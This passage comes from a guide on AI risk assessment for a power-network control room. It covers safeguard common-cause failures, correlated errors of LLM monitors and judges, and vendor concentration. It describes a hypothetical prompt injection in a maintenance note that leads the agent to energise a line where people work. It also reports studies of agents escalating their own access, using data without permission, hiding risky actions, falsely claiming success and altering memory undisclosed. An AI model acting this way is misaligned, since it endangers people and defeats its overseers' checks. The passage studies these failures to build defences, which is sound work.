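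The numbers are deliberately extreme, and the gap is much smaller when the individual risks are low. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, to use GovAI's example, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent. The second model nearly doubles the total risk, which also undermines the idea that a company adds little risk by doing what its competitor has already done.

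GovAI gives further reasons to doubt that idea. When more people use a model, its mistaken advice harms more people. A criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may get more from two models than from one. A company also has trouble judging a competitor's safeguards, because many are confidential. The control-room operator could at least use its own past faults to test a rival's model before using that model as a baseline.

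The Forum's survey shows that companies used different baselines in June 2025. Anthropic compared a model without its safeguards against a fixed baseline from 2023. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. If another company had already released a similar model, a new model could therefore add a lot of risk by Anthropic's measure and none by Meta's.

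OpenAI used more than one baseline. To choose which capabilities to track, it compares them with older tools under its "net new" criterion. A separate clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but every company could still weaken its safeguards while staying slightly more protective than its least careful competitor.

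### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

The simplest way to prevent drift is to keep the baseline fixed. If the operator always compared the agent with the original $1 million and allowed a total increase of 20 per cent, the first update in the table would pass and the second would fail.

The Frontier Model Forum raises two objections. The first is that a company that holds to a 2023 standard could fall behind competitors that don't, and may be unable to keep it up without industry-wide rules. The second is that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The control-room operator can largely ignore the first objection, because it isn't racing another operator to release anything. The second is harder to avoid, because in five years its network may have thousands more solar panels, and its old software may have no template for the faults they cause. The operator should record how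 the conventional software performs before switching it off, and keep a working copy for as long as it can. When the comparison stops making sense, it will have to choose a new baseline, and it should record how much the risk had grown by then so that the register still includes that growth.

An absolute limit needs no baseline. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *CENTRY* proposes a similar limit for AI, a "risk budget" that restricts how much risk each component of a system may contribute.

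Such limits are useful only if the estimates behind them are accurate. Suppose the operator decided that no more than one switching sequence in 10,000 may endanger a crew. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit, it would need to see about 30,000 sequences in a row without a dangerous one. At 2,000 sequences a year, this would take 15 years, and the vendor could not change the model during that time. Replaying old faults would be quicker, but it would not show how the model handles conditions that have not occurred before, such as an unprecedented storm.

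European railways have a more practical safeguard against drift. When a company changes part of a railway, the European Commission expects it to judge whether that change is significant when combined with all other safety-related changes to the same part since the last full assessment. Several small changes can therefore count as a significant one. The operator could apply this rule to vendor updates with little extra work by comparing each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model it fully assessed.

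Some changes happen without a new release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm a model will do later, because users can fine-tune it in ways that weaken its protections. It recommends stating in advance which changes will trigger a new comparison. For the control room, these could include further training on switching logs, a new tool or a new source of data.

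Alaga and Chen ask companies to state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The operator can meet the first request by writing in its scope statement: "We compare the agent with the conventional software as it ran in its last year of service." Each row for a shared hazard should also give the total risk beside the increase, so that a manager who reads "+$100,000" can see whether the baseline risk was $50,000 or $900,000.

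The operator should apply any absolute limit to the control room as a whole. A limit in the AI register would put a generator that fails half its tests back on the AI team's list, even though the agent has no effect on the generator. The limit fits better in the enterprise register, because the executives who read that register can pay for a new generator.

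## Failure modes shared by safeguards and by deployments

Comparing the agent with the conventional software shows how much the agent adds to each hazard, but not whether several safeguards could fail together. In the control room, a dangerous switching sequence has to get past both the monitor and the engineer who approves sequences. Suppose the operator has improved the monitor by adding a second language model that checks each sequence and raises an alarm if it looks dangerous.

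A *shared failure mode* is a way of failing that several safeguards, or several deployments, have in common. A shared hazard is one that the comparable installation also has, and a single fault can be both. Suppose one router carries the monitor's data and the live measurements on the approval screen. A router can break in any control room, so its failure is a shared hazard. It is also a shared failure mode because it affects both safeguards. The agent connects by another route and keeps proposing sequences, but the monitor has nothing to check, and the engineer approves the sequences using measurements that are ten minutes old.

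| Fault | Does the conventional control room have it? | Can it defeat both safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| The router breaks | Yes | Yes, both depend on it |
| The approval screen goes blank | Yes | No, the monitor still works |
| The monitor's model misreads an abbreviation that engineers know | No | No, the engineer can still spot the mistake |
| The agent's summary omits a crew, and the monitor and engineer both rely on it | No | Yes, neither has any information about the crew |

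If the assessors exclude the router because every control room has one, they also exclude one of the easiest ways to lose both safeguards.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call the failure of several components from one cause a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of spare components, and they date the first nuclear guideline on modelling them to 1975.

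The simplest model uses a number called the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each of two safeguards fails with probability Q when the control room needs it, the chance that both fail is roughly:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers a common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. If 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, the calculation becomes:

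- Common cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate failures: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081
- Total: about 0.0011

The chance of both safeguards failing is about eleven times higher than if their failures were independent, and the common cause accounts for more than 90 per cent of it. A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of all three failing to one in a million, but with β at 10 per cent the chance stays at about one in 1,000.

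The model makes strong assumptions. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. PTC's version also ignores separate failures that coincide, so it would leave out the 0.000081. The calculation above treats the two safeguards as equally reliable, although an engineer and a computer program are very different. When the router breaks, an experienced engineer might notice that the measurements have stopped changing and phone the crew, in which case the model would overestimate the danger.

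Nuclear analysts estimate these numbers from records. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff at Idaho National Laboratory search power plants' failure reports for common-cause events and enter them in a database. In the simplest case, if 20 of 200 recorded pump failures had a common cause, β would be 0.1. Many analysts use a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes this model as using an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures.

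The analysts also have to decide which components belong in a group. The NRC looks for similarities such as the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment, but acknowledges that uncertainties in its modelling can lead it to overestimate common-cause failures. When inspectors find a deficiency that could also have affected a component's backups, the NRC adjusts its estimate of the chance that the component and its backups fail together. The control-room operator could follow this practice. If the monitor misses a dangerous sequence because of a confusing abbreviation, the operator should check whether it confuses the engineers too.

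The operator has no database of failed AI monitors. It could run a direct test by planting 10,000 dangerous sequences, and would expect the monitor and the engineer to both miss one of them if their failures were independent, or about 11 if β were 10 per cent. A program could check that many sequences fairly quickly, but the engineers could not. It would be more practical to list everything each safeguard depends on, including its power supply, network, user accounts, data and model. Anything on both lists could be a common cause of failure.

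### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The operator might buy the agent's and the monitor's models from different companies, hoping that the two will make different mistakes. Studies since 2025 suggest that this helps less than the operator might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking wrong answers at random. The figures were 42 and 13 per cent for 349 models on another set of questions. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

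Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer that would also fool many people, so finding that models share more mistakes than random guessing would produce is only a weak reason for concern. A stronger reason is that the overlap grows as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. It found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

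Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is close to the monitor's job. Nine models marked answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, 51 per cent against 41. A monitor may therefore be least likely to catch the mistakes it would have made itself. These results are correlations and do not prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

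A panel of models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. To measure how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used a standard formula:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may have been defensible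 readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a task with clearer answers. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, and each pair already had a trusted answer. The table gives results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
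|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but together they provided less than one and a half independent votes. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. Adding the small models made the panel much more independent but slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the three leading models alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate (71 per cent against 68). The operator should therefore consider both accuracy and independence, and test candidate monitors on its own switching sequences.

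These correlations can be converted into a chance of joint failure. If two safeguards each fail with probability *p* and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, the probability of joint failure is again about 0.0011. With ρ at 0.56, it is about 0.0056, or 56 times the figure for independent failures. The operator should not use 0.56 as an estimate for its own control room, because judging chatbot answers is very different from checking switching sequences. But without better evidence, it would be reckless to assume that the correlation is zero.

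How an operator combines several models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. When a switching sequence could be dangerous, it may therefore be better to let any one model stop it than to count votes, though this would cause more false alarms. If each of 15 models independently objected to 2 per cent of safe sequences, together they would stop about 26 per cent of them, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the objections.

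### Useful redundancy and common inputs

Safeguards that share some failures can still be worth having. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that their mistakes weren't independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

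At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet when the programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. About 68 per cent of the possible groups had no failures. An operator that rejects a second safeguard because it isn't fully independent of the first could give up a large improvement.

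Ron and colleagues traced many of the common failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Every program had the same specification, so using another model or programming language could not remove the ambiguity. The control room has a similar problem with the connector that shortens maintenance notes. If the connector drops the warning about a crew, and the agent and the monitor both read the shortened note, neither will find the warning, even if different companies made their models. The operator would do better to let the monitor read the full note directly from the records system.

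Using models to build safeguards can also introduce common causes of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write, defend and test software, a flaw can pass through all three stages because the models have the same blind spots. The argument is conceptual, but the mistake is easy to make. An operator in a hurry might use the agent's own model to write both the monitor and the tests.

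### Do alignment techniques fail independently?

Vendors use *alignment techniques* to make models behave as their developers intend. Some vendors describe their approach as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the failure of one doesn't lead to disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated.

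Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven failure modes and judged which technique was vulnerable to which. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

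Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training, such as practice at writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

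The two techniques that use AI supervisors could also fail if the models colluded. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to the last condition on the list, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the most pressing areas for research.

Some combinations of safeguards looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both in Dung and Mai's table, though they stress that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

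Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and the operator should not turn it into a beta factor. They count a technique as vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, so two techniques with the same mark could have very different chances of failing and may not both fail when the condition occurs. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, they discuss deception and collusion as possible problems in the text but mark the technique as safe from both in the table.

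Their advice on priorities is more useful to an operator. They argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Suppose the control room's monitor misses one dangerous sequence in 100, and the operator has room for one more check. A second AI monitor would also miss one in 100, but half of its misses would share a cause with the first monitor's, so about one sequence in 200 would get past both. A simple rule that blocks power to any line with a crew logged on it might miss five in 100. If its misses were independent of the monitor's, only one sequence in 2,000 would get past both, a tenth as many as with the second AI monitor. To keep its misses independent, the rule would need to get its crew records from somewhere other than the connector.

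### Many deployments with one provider

The operator can reduce common causes of failure inside its own control room, but it has little influence over the other companies that use the same vendor. If 40 electricity network operators run the same agent, a faulty update could cause it to give them all the same bad advice on the same morning, and a vendor outage could leave them all without the agent.

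Financial authorities have begun to study this kind of dependence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, published *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), with a case study on companies that supply AI to financial firms. The FSB links reliance on a few critical providers to three vulnerabilities:

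- Criticality: how much a firm's important work depends on the service.
- Concentration: how far the sector relies on the same few providers.
- Substitutability: how easily a firm could replace the provider.

The control-room operator can assess criticality and substitutability itself, by switching the agent off for a night and finding out how long changing vendors would take. It can't measure concentration without knowing what other operators have bought. Changing vendors may not reduce concentration much, since both vendors could rent computers from the same cloud company. The FSB notes that global technology providers now control more parts of the AI supply chain.

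Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the FSB's warning that regulators are still at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks, and that limited data and transparency make dependence on outside providers hard to monitor. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, was more reassuring in a Helsinki presentation, saying that the growth in AI use had not yet been transformational and that existing rules already addressed many of the vulnerabilities. Those rules cover finance, so an electricity network operator can't assume that its own regulator has equivalent ones.

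### Can one site's register include an aggregate failure?

A register that records only one site's likelihoods and losses can miss whether failures at different sites would happen separately or together. Suppose each of the 40 operators has a 1 per cent chance of losing the agent on any given day. On average, 0.4 operators lose it each day, whether or not the failures have a common cause. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more operators lose it on the same day is less than one in 100 billion. If every failure comes from the vendor, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that all 40 lose it together. Each operator would enter 1 per cent in its register in either case, so adding the 40 registers together would not reveal the difference.

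The difference matters if simultaneous failures do more damage. Suppose a day without the agent costs an operator $50,000 when its neighbours can lend it engineers who know how to write switching sequences by hand. If the neighbours have lost the agent too, they need their own engineers, and the day costs $200,000. With 3.65 such days a year, the expected loss is about $180,000 if the failures are separate and $730,000 if they all come from the vendor. The operator's threshold is $250,000, so the risk would be on the list only in the second case.

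A site's register can therefore include its own part of an aggregate failure, if the assessors check their assumptions about outside help. An entry for "Agent unavailable" would be based on the assumption that neighbouring operators can lend engineers. Changing it to "Agent unavailable here and at neighbouring operators" would remove that assumption and give the control-room manager a reason to train more people to write sequences by hand.

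Some aggregate harm doesn't affect the individual site. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that used language models to choose job applicants, with each company interviewing the top quarter. If 20 companies chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But a company could not tell from its own records whether the models were repeatedly rejecting the same good applicants, because it would have interviewed a quarter of all applicants as planned.

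A risk like this needs an owner who can see several sites. Even the nuclear industry has not fully settled how to handle the problem, and the NRC has discussed the need for revised guidance on common-cause failures that affect more than one reactor unit. For the control rooms, there are three plausible owners:

- The **operator** can own the effects on its customers and its ability to work without the agent, but it can't make its neighbours choose another vendor.
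- The **vendor** knows who its customers are and controls the updates. It could update four control rooms first and wait a week before updating the other 36, so that a bad update would reach fewer sites. But it has little commercial reason to tell customers that too many of them depend on it.
- The **regulator** could require operators to report which models and cloud providers they use, and could keep a register for the whole sector. It is the best owner for concentration, if it has the legal power to collect the information.

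The operator should ask the vendor and the regulator whether they accept their parts of the risk. If neither does, the operator should keep the entry in its own register and record that the sector-wide risk has no owner.

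## How an excluded shared hazard can raise an AI-specific risk

Two hazards can combine even if each has an owner. In the control room, the IT department may be responsible for network outages and the AI assessors for wrong switching commands. Neither team would then estimate how often the agent gives a wrong command during an outage.

### Five ways the hazards can combine

A shared hazard can start an accident that only the AI agent makes possible. For example, an intruder steals a crew supervisor's password and adds a sentence to a maintenance note telling the agent to treat line 14 as clear. The agent obeys and drafts a sequence that would put voltage on a line where people are working. The password theft itself still belongs in the IT register.

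A shared hazard can also disable a safeguard. A power cut stops the monitor because nobody connected its server to the backup batteries. The agent keeps running in the vendor's cloud, and the connector and approval screens stay on because they have their own batteries. The power cut removes one of the two safeguards that could have stopped wrong commands, although it doesn't cause any itself.

Sometimes the shared hazard changes how the AI behaves. For example, the link to the substations fails and the agent, without permission, searches the shared folders and uses numbers from a planning study from last March instead of reporting that it has no measurements.

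The AI can also make the shared hazard more frequent or more severe. Whenever the agent can't open a file, it sends the IT department a request for access. Administrators who used to change permissions twice a month now do it ten times a week, and they could make a mistake each time.

The two hazards together can slow the response. If the agent places a fault on the wrong line, the dispatcher sends a crew to the wrong valley. The dispatcher would normally call them back within ten minutes, but during a network outage nobody can reach them, and they discover the mistake when they arrive two hours later.

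The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020), an optional handbook of good practice for nuclear work, advises assessors to consider whether ordinary hazards they have screened out might still start accidents involving other hazards. The earlier edition (U.S. Department of Energy, 2003) was firmer, stating that such hazards "must still be considered as initiators".

An operator that followed this advice exactly could still miss the power cut that stops the monitor, because the power cut doesn't initiate the accident. The Department's main standard is broader because it also brings back hazards that contribute to a significant release.

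### Calculating the accident rate

All the inputs in this calculation are invented. The agent issues 2 harmful commands a year, and the safeguards miss 1 in 100. The AI register therefore shows:

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 accidents a year

That is one accident every 50 years. The IT register has a separate row for network faults, which are present 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

During a network fault, the monitor receives nothing to check and the engineer sees old measurements. In the worst case, they miss every harmful command. If the agent keeps issuing harmful commands at its usual rate, the two parts of the year contribute:

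- Network working: 0.99 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.0198
- Network fault: 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02

The total is about 0.04, twice the register's figure. Those 88 hours carry as much risk as the rest of the year.

If the agent also issues harmful commands at five times the usual rate during a fault, because it is working from old data, the fault's contribution rises to 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.1. The total rises to about 0.12 accidents a year (roughly one every eight years), which is six times the register's figure.

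The general formula is:

accident rate = sum over all conditions of (share of time × command rate × miss probability)

Assessors therefore have to calculate the risk by multiplying the command rate by the miss probability within each condition and then averaging the products over all conditions.

A conscientious assessor might instead try to correct each row separately. Over the whole year, the agent issues an average of 2.08 harmful commands and the safeguards miss an average of 1.99 per cent. Both averages are right, but multiplying them gives 0.041, only about a third of the true figure. The missing part is the *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

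average of (rate × miss probability) = average rate × average miss probability + covariance

0.1198 = 0.0414 + 0.0784

Scoring the two hazards in separate rows omits the covariance, because neither row records that the agent's command rate is highest when the safeguards are down. If the command rate had stayed at 2 throughout, the covariance would have been zero, and an assessor could have reached 0.04 just by using the correct average miss probability.

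A storm can raise the agent's rate of harmful commands even if the agent behaves no differently. The storm brings down power lines and communications masts together, so the agent may have to draft five times as many sequences during the hours when the network is most likely to fail. If it makes the same proportion of mistakes, it will issue five times as many harmful commands an hour.

*Hazards and hazard combinations relevant for the safety of nuclear power plants* (Decker, Brinkman and Raimond, 2017) distinguishes hazards that cause one another from hazards that share a root cause, such as the high wind, lightning and heavy rain that come with a cold front. An assessor who asked only whether network outages cause wrong commands could miss that a storm can cause both.

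### Do faults make agents behave worse?

The factor of five is a guess, and published experiments give some support to both larger and smaller numbers.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple computer tasks, such as summarising a file, and introduced ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a web page that would not load or a lack of permission. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them to do anything harmful. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors (about 65 per cent), the agent did something the study rated as medium or high risk. Some agents searched unrelated files, raised their own access rights or emailed strangers to ask for the data.

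The agents took 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in the runs with errors, about 160 times the rate of 0.41 in successful runs without errors. The operator should not put that ratio in its register. The lower rate is very uncertain because it comes from only three flagged behaviours in 406 runs, two of them minor. Several of the agents also had full access to the machine, which the control-room agent should not have, and searching the wrong folder is much less serious than energising the wrong line. Still, Jha and colleagues found unsafe behaviour with every combination of model and agent software they tested, and asking the models to think for longer did not reduce it.

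The agents also failed to mention 41 per cent of the medium- and high-risk actions they completed. An engineer who relied on the agent's summary during an outage might never learn that its measurements came from last March.

Reported incidents with coding agents fit this pattern. According to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), agents in these incidents often made unauthorised changes and misleading claims of success instead of stopping safely, although a collection of incidents can't show how often this happens per task.

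Other faults seem to matter much less. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated a memory fault by flipping two random bits in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They ran agents through scenarios in which the agent could choose a harmful action. One Qwen model chose it in 42.2 per cent of runs with a fault and 33.3 per cent of runs without, or about 1.3 times as often. Two other models chose it less often with a fault than without: a newer Qwen model (3.4 per cent against 5.6) and IBM's Granite (4.5 against 5.6). Rubey and colleagues want more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation, so the real effect could be close to zero.

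Averaged across all the memory faults, the success rate of prompt injection changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, but a rare fault can have a much larger effect. The researchers took one fault that had led to a successful attack and repeated it across the whole test. Attacks on the affected model then succeeded 43 per cent of the time instead of 31, and in one group of workplace tasks the rate rose from 57 to 92 per cent. The model did its ordinary work as well as before, so a vendor that checked only its performance would have found nothing wrong.

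The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results can't be compared precisely. Still, a fault that blocks the agent's task, such as a network outage in the control room, is probably more dangerous than one that slightly corrupts its model.

With so little evidence, the operator should use a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little historical data. It points out that engineers can calculate a power system's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but that neural networks don't divide neatly into parts. If the operator assumed that a network fault multiplies the rate of harmful commands by between 1 and 10, it would get between 0.04 and 0.22 accidents a year, and even the low end is twice the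 register's figure.

The operator could narrow the range by replaying 2,000 old faults, about a year's work for the agent, first with the network working and then with the measurements cut off. If the invented figures were right, the agent would issue about 2 harmful commands in the first run and 10 in the second. The test would not capture the extra workload of a storm, which the operator could estimate from its fault log.

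### When the interaction is too small to matter

Three numbers determine how much a fault adds to the register's figure:

increase = p × (k × r − 1)

Here *p* is the share of time the fault is present, *k* is the factor by which it multiplies the rate of harmful commands, and *r* is the factor by which it multiplies the miss probability. In the example, the increase is 0.01 × (5 × 100 − 1) = 4.99 times the original figure, so the total is about six times the original.

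Each row below changes one thing in that example.

| Change | Accidents a year | Compared with the register's figure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 | 6 times |
| Engineers still catch half of the harmful commands during a fault | 0.07 | 3.5 times |
| The fault is present for only one hour a year | 0.021 | 1.06 times |
| The safeguards normally miss half of the harmful commands | 1.09 | 1.09 times (the register shows 1 a year) |
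| The agent stops whenever the fault occurs | 0.0198 | 0.99 times |

An interaction is therefore small if the fault is very rare, leaves the safeguards mostly working, or also stops the agent. It also makes little relative difference if the safeguards were already poor, so an operator with excellent safeguards has more reason to worry about outages than one with bad safeguards, although its total risk is much lower.

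Whether the interaction needs a row in the register also depends on the cost of an accident. If each accident costs $5 million, 0.02 accidents a year means an expected annual loss of $100,000. The fault adds about that much if it only disables the safeguards, which is below the operator's $250,000 threshold. If it also multiplies the rate of harmful commands by five, it adds about $500,000 a year, and the interaction needs a row.

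### Screening by pairs

Assessors can record how shared hazards affect AI-specific risks without copying the whole IT register into their own. A new row only needs to cover the combination, such as "network fault while the agent is working", and most combinations won't need a row.

A team can look for shared hazards that raise AI-specific risks by asking, for every pairing of the two, whether the hazards make each other worse, but this is practical only for a small register. The control room's five shared and four AI-specific hazards make 20 pairs, which a team could discuss in a morning. A register with 10 shared and 8 AI-specific hazards makes 80 pairs, which would take more than 13 hours at ten minutes each. Asking about all five forms of interaction would mean 400 questions. The team would probably tire before the end and start answering "no" by default.

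Taekema and Brinkman screened pairs of hazards for the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands (*Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, 2019). They included the six hazards left after the ordinary screening and added back extreme rain and extreme snow, which had been excluded because the reactor's design could withstand them. A plant that can withstand one hazard alone may not withstand it combined with another. In their example, a structure can withstand a falling container on a calm day but perhaps not in an extreme wind.

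They considered each of the eight hazards followed by every hazard on the list, including itself, which makes 64 ordered pairs. The order matters because a strong wind can lead to a flood inside the building, but a flood inside the building can't cause a strong wind. They dropped a pair if it met any of these criteria:

- Another analysis already covers the combination.
- The combination affects the main safety systems no more than one of its hazards does alone.
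- The combination is rarer than a set threshold.

Every pair met at least one of them, partly because the earlier analysis used cautious assumptions. Assessors can therefore take interactions seriously without adding anything to the list.

The second criterion would remove several pairs in the control room. A server-room fire stops the connector, the monitor and the approval screen together, so a hidden instruction can't reach the switches during the fire, and the combination is no worse than the fire alone. The criterion would not remove the pair of wrong advice from the agent and a power cut that stops only the monitor, because the advice is more dangerous without the monitor.

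For the third criterion, Taekema and Brinkman estimate how often two independent hazards overlap:

overlaps a year = F(A) × F(B) × T / 8,760

F(A) and F(B) are the number of times each hazard occurs in a year, T is the plant's recovery time from hazard A in hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With four network faults a year, 22 hours to recover from each and two harmful commands a year, the result is 4 × 2 × 22 / 8,760, or about 0.02. This matches the amount the fault added when the agent's command rate stayed constant. If the fault makes harmful commands more likely, the assessors need the rate of harmful commands during the fault instead of the usual rate.

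The recovery time can be much longer than the hazard itself. *External Hazards*, a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of an earthquake that lasts less than a minute but affects a plant for weeks. If heavy rain arrives before the repairs are finished, it may do more damage than usual. In the control room, the monitor might not restart by itself when the network returns. If nobody noticed until 88 hours after the fault began, the overlap would be four times as large, at about 0.08 a year.

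An agent's response to a fault can prolong the fault's effects. In one run described by Jha and colleagues, an agent couldn't reach a file because of what looked like a network block. It found a workaround and saved the instructions for it to its long-term memory, where later agents could read them. It told the user about the workaround but not about the change to its memory. The effects of such a fault would last until somebody checked the memory.

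Assessors can save work by first identifying which pairs of hazards have a plausible connection. Decker and colleagues counted 5,151 possible combinations of external hazards at nuclear plants. Experts judged 577 of them, about 11 per cent, to be more likely than chance alone would suggest. The same proportion of 80 pairs would be about nine, though nobody knows whether it holds for AI hazards. The hazards in the remaining pairs can still coincide by chance, but assessors can deal with those cases quickly using the overlap formula.

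ONR suggests starting with the most significant hazards and looking for combinations with others of equal or lesser significance. A team that runs out of time will then have discussed the pairs likely to matter most. A team that reviews only pairs can still miss accidents that need three hazards. With 10 shared and 8 AI-specific hazards, there are 360 combinations of two shared hazards and one AI-specific hazard, and few teams would go through them all.

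### Starting from the safeguards

Assessors can search more quickly by starting with the safeguards. They can reuse the list of what each safeguard depends on, which also helps them find common causes of failure. For each dependency, they ask which shared hazards could make it unavailable and whether the agent would keep working during that time.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Shared hazards that could disable it while the agent keeps working |
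|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Power for its server, a network link, permission to read the agent's logs | Power loss, network outage, misconfigured permissions |
| The engineer's approval | Current measurements, complete notes, secure accounts | Network outage, stolen credentials |
| A call to bring back a crew | Phone or radio, a current list of crews | Power loss, network outage |

The team has eight questions to answer, one for each dependency, compared with 20 for the pairs. The table also covers some combinations of three hazards, because a safeguard that is already down stays down whatever else goes wrong. The network outage appears in every row, so the assessors should start there. The server-room fire doesn't appear in the table, so the operator can continue to exclude it.

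This search often leads to a simple control. ONR tells its inspectors to be especially wary when a plant runs while equipment it depends on for safety, such as monitoring equipment under repair, is out of service. The operator should either run the plant in a way that doesn't need the missing equipment or provide a substitute. In the control room, a small program could hold back all the agent's sequences whenever the monitor has sent nothing for a minute or the measurements are out of date. If this always worked, the accident rate would fall from 0.12 to just under 0.02 a year. If it failed in one out of ten network faults, the rate would be about 0.03.

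The drawback is that the operator would lose the agent in a storm, when the engineers need help most. Jha and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered stopping agents that took an unusually large number of steps. Stopping them could prevent some unsafe behaviour, but it would make the agents much less useful. The operator should account for slower repairs in its decision.

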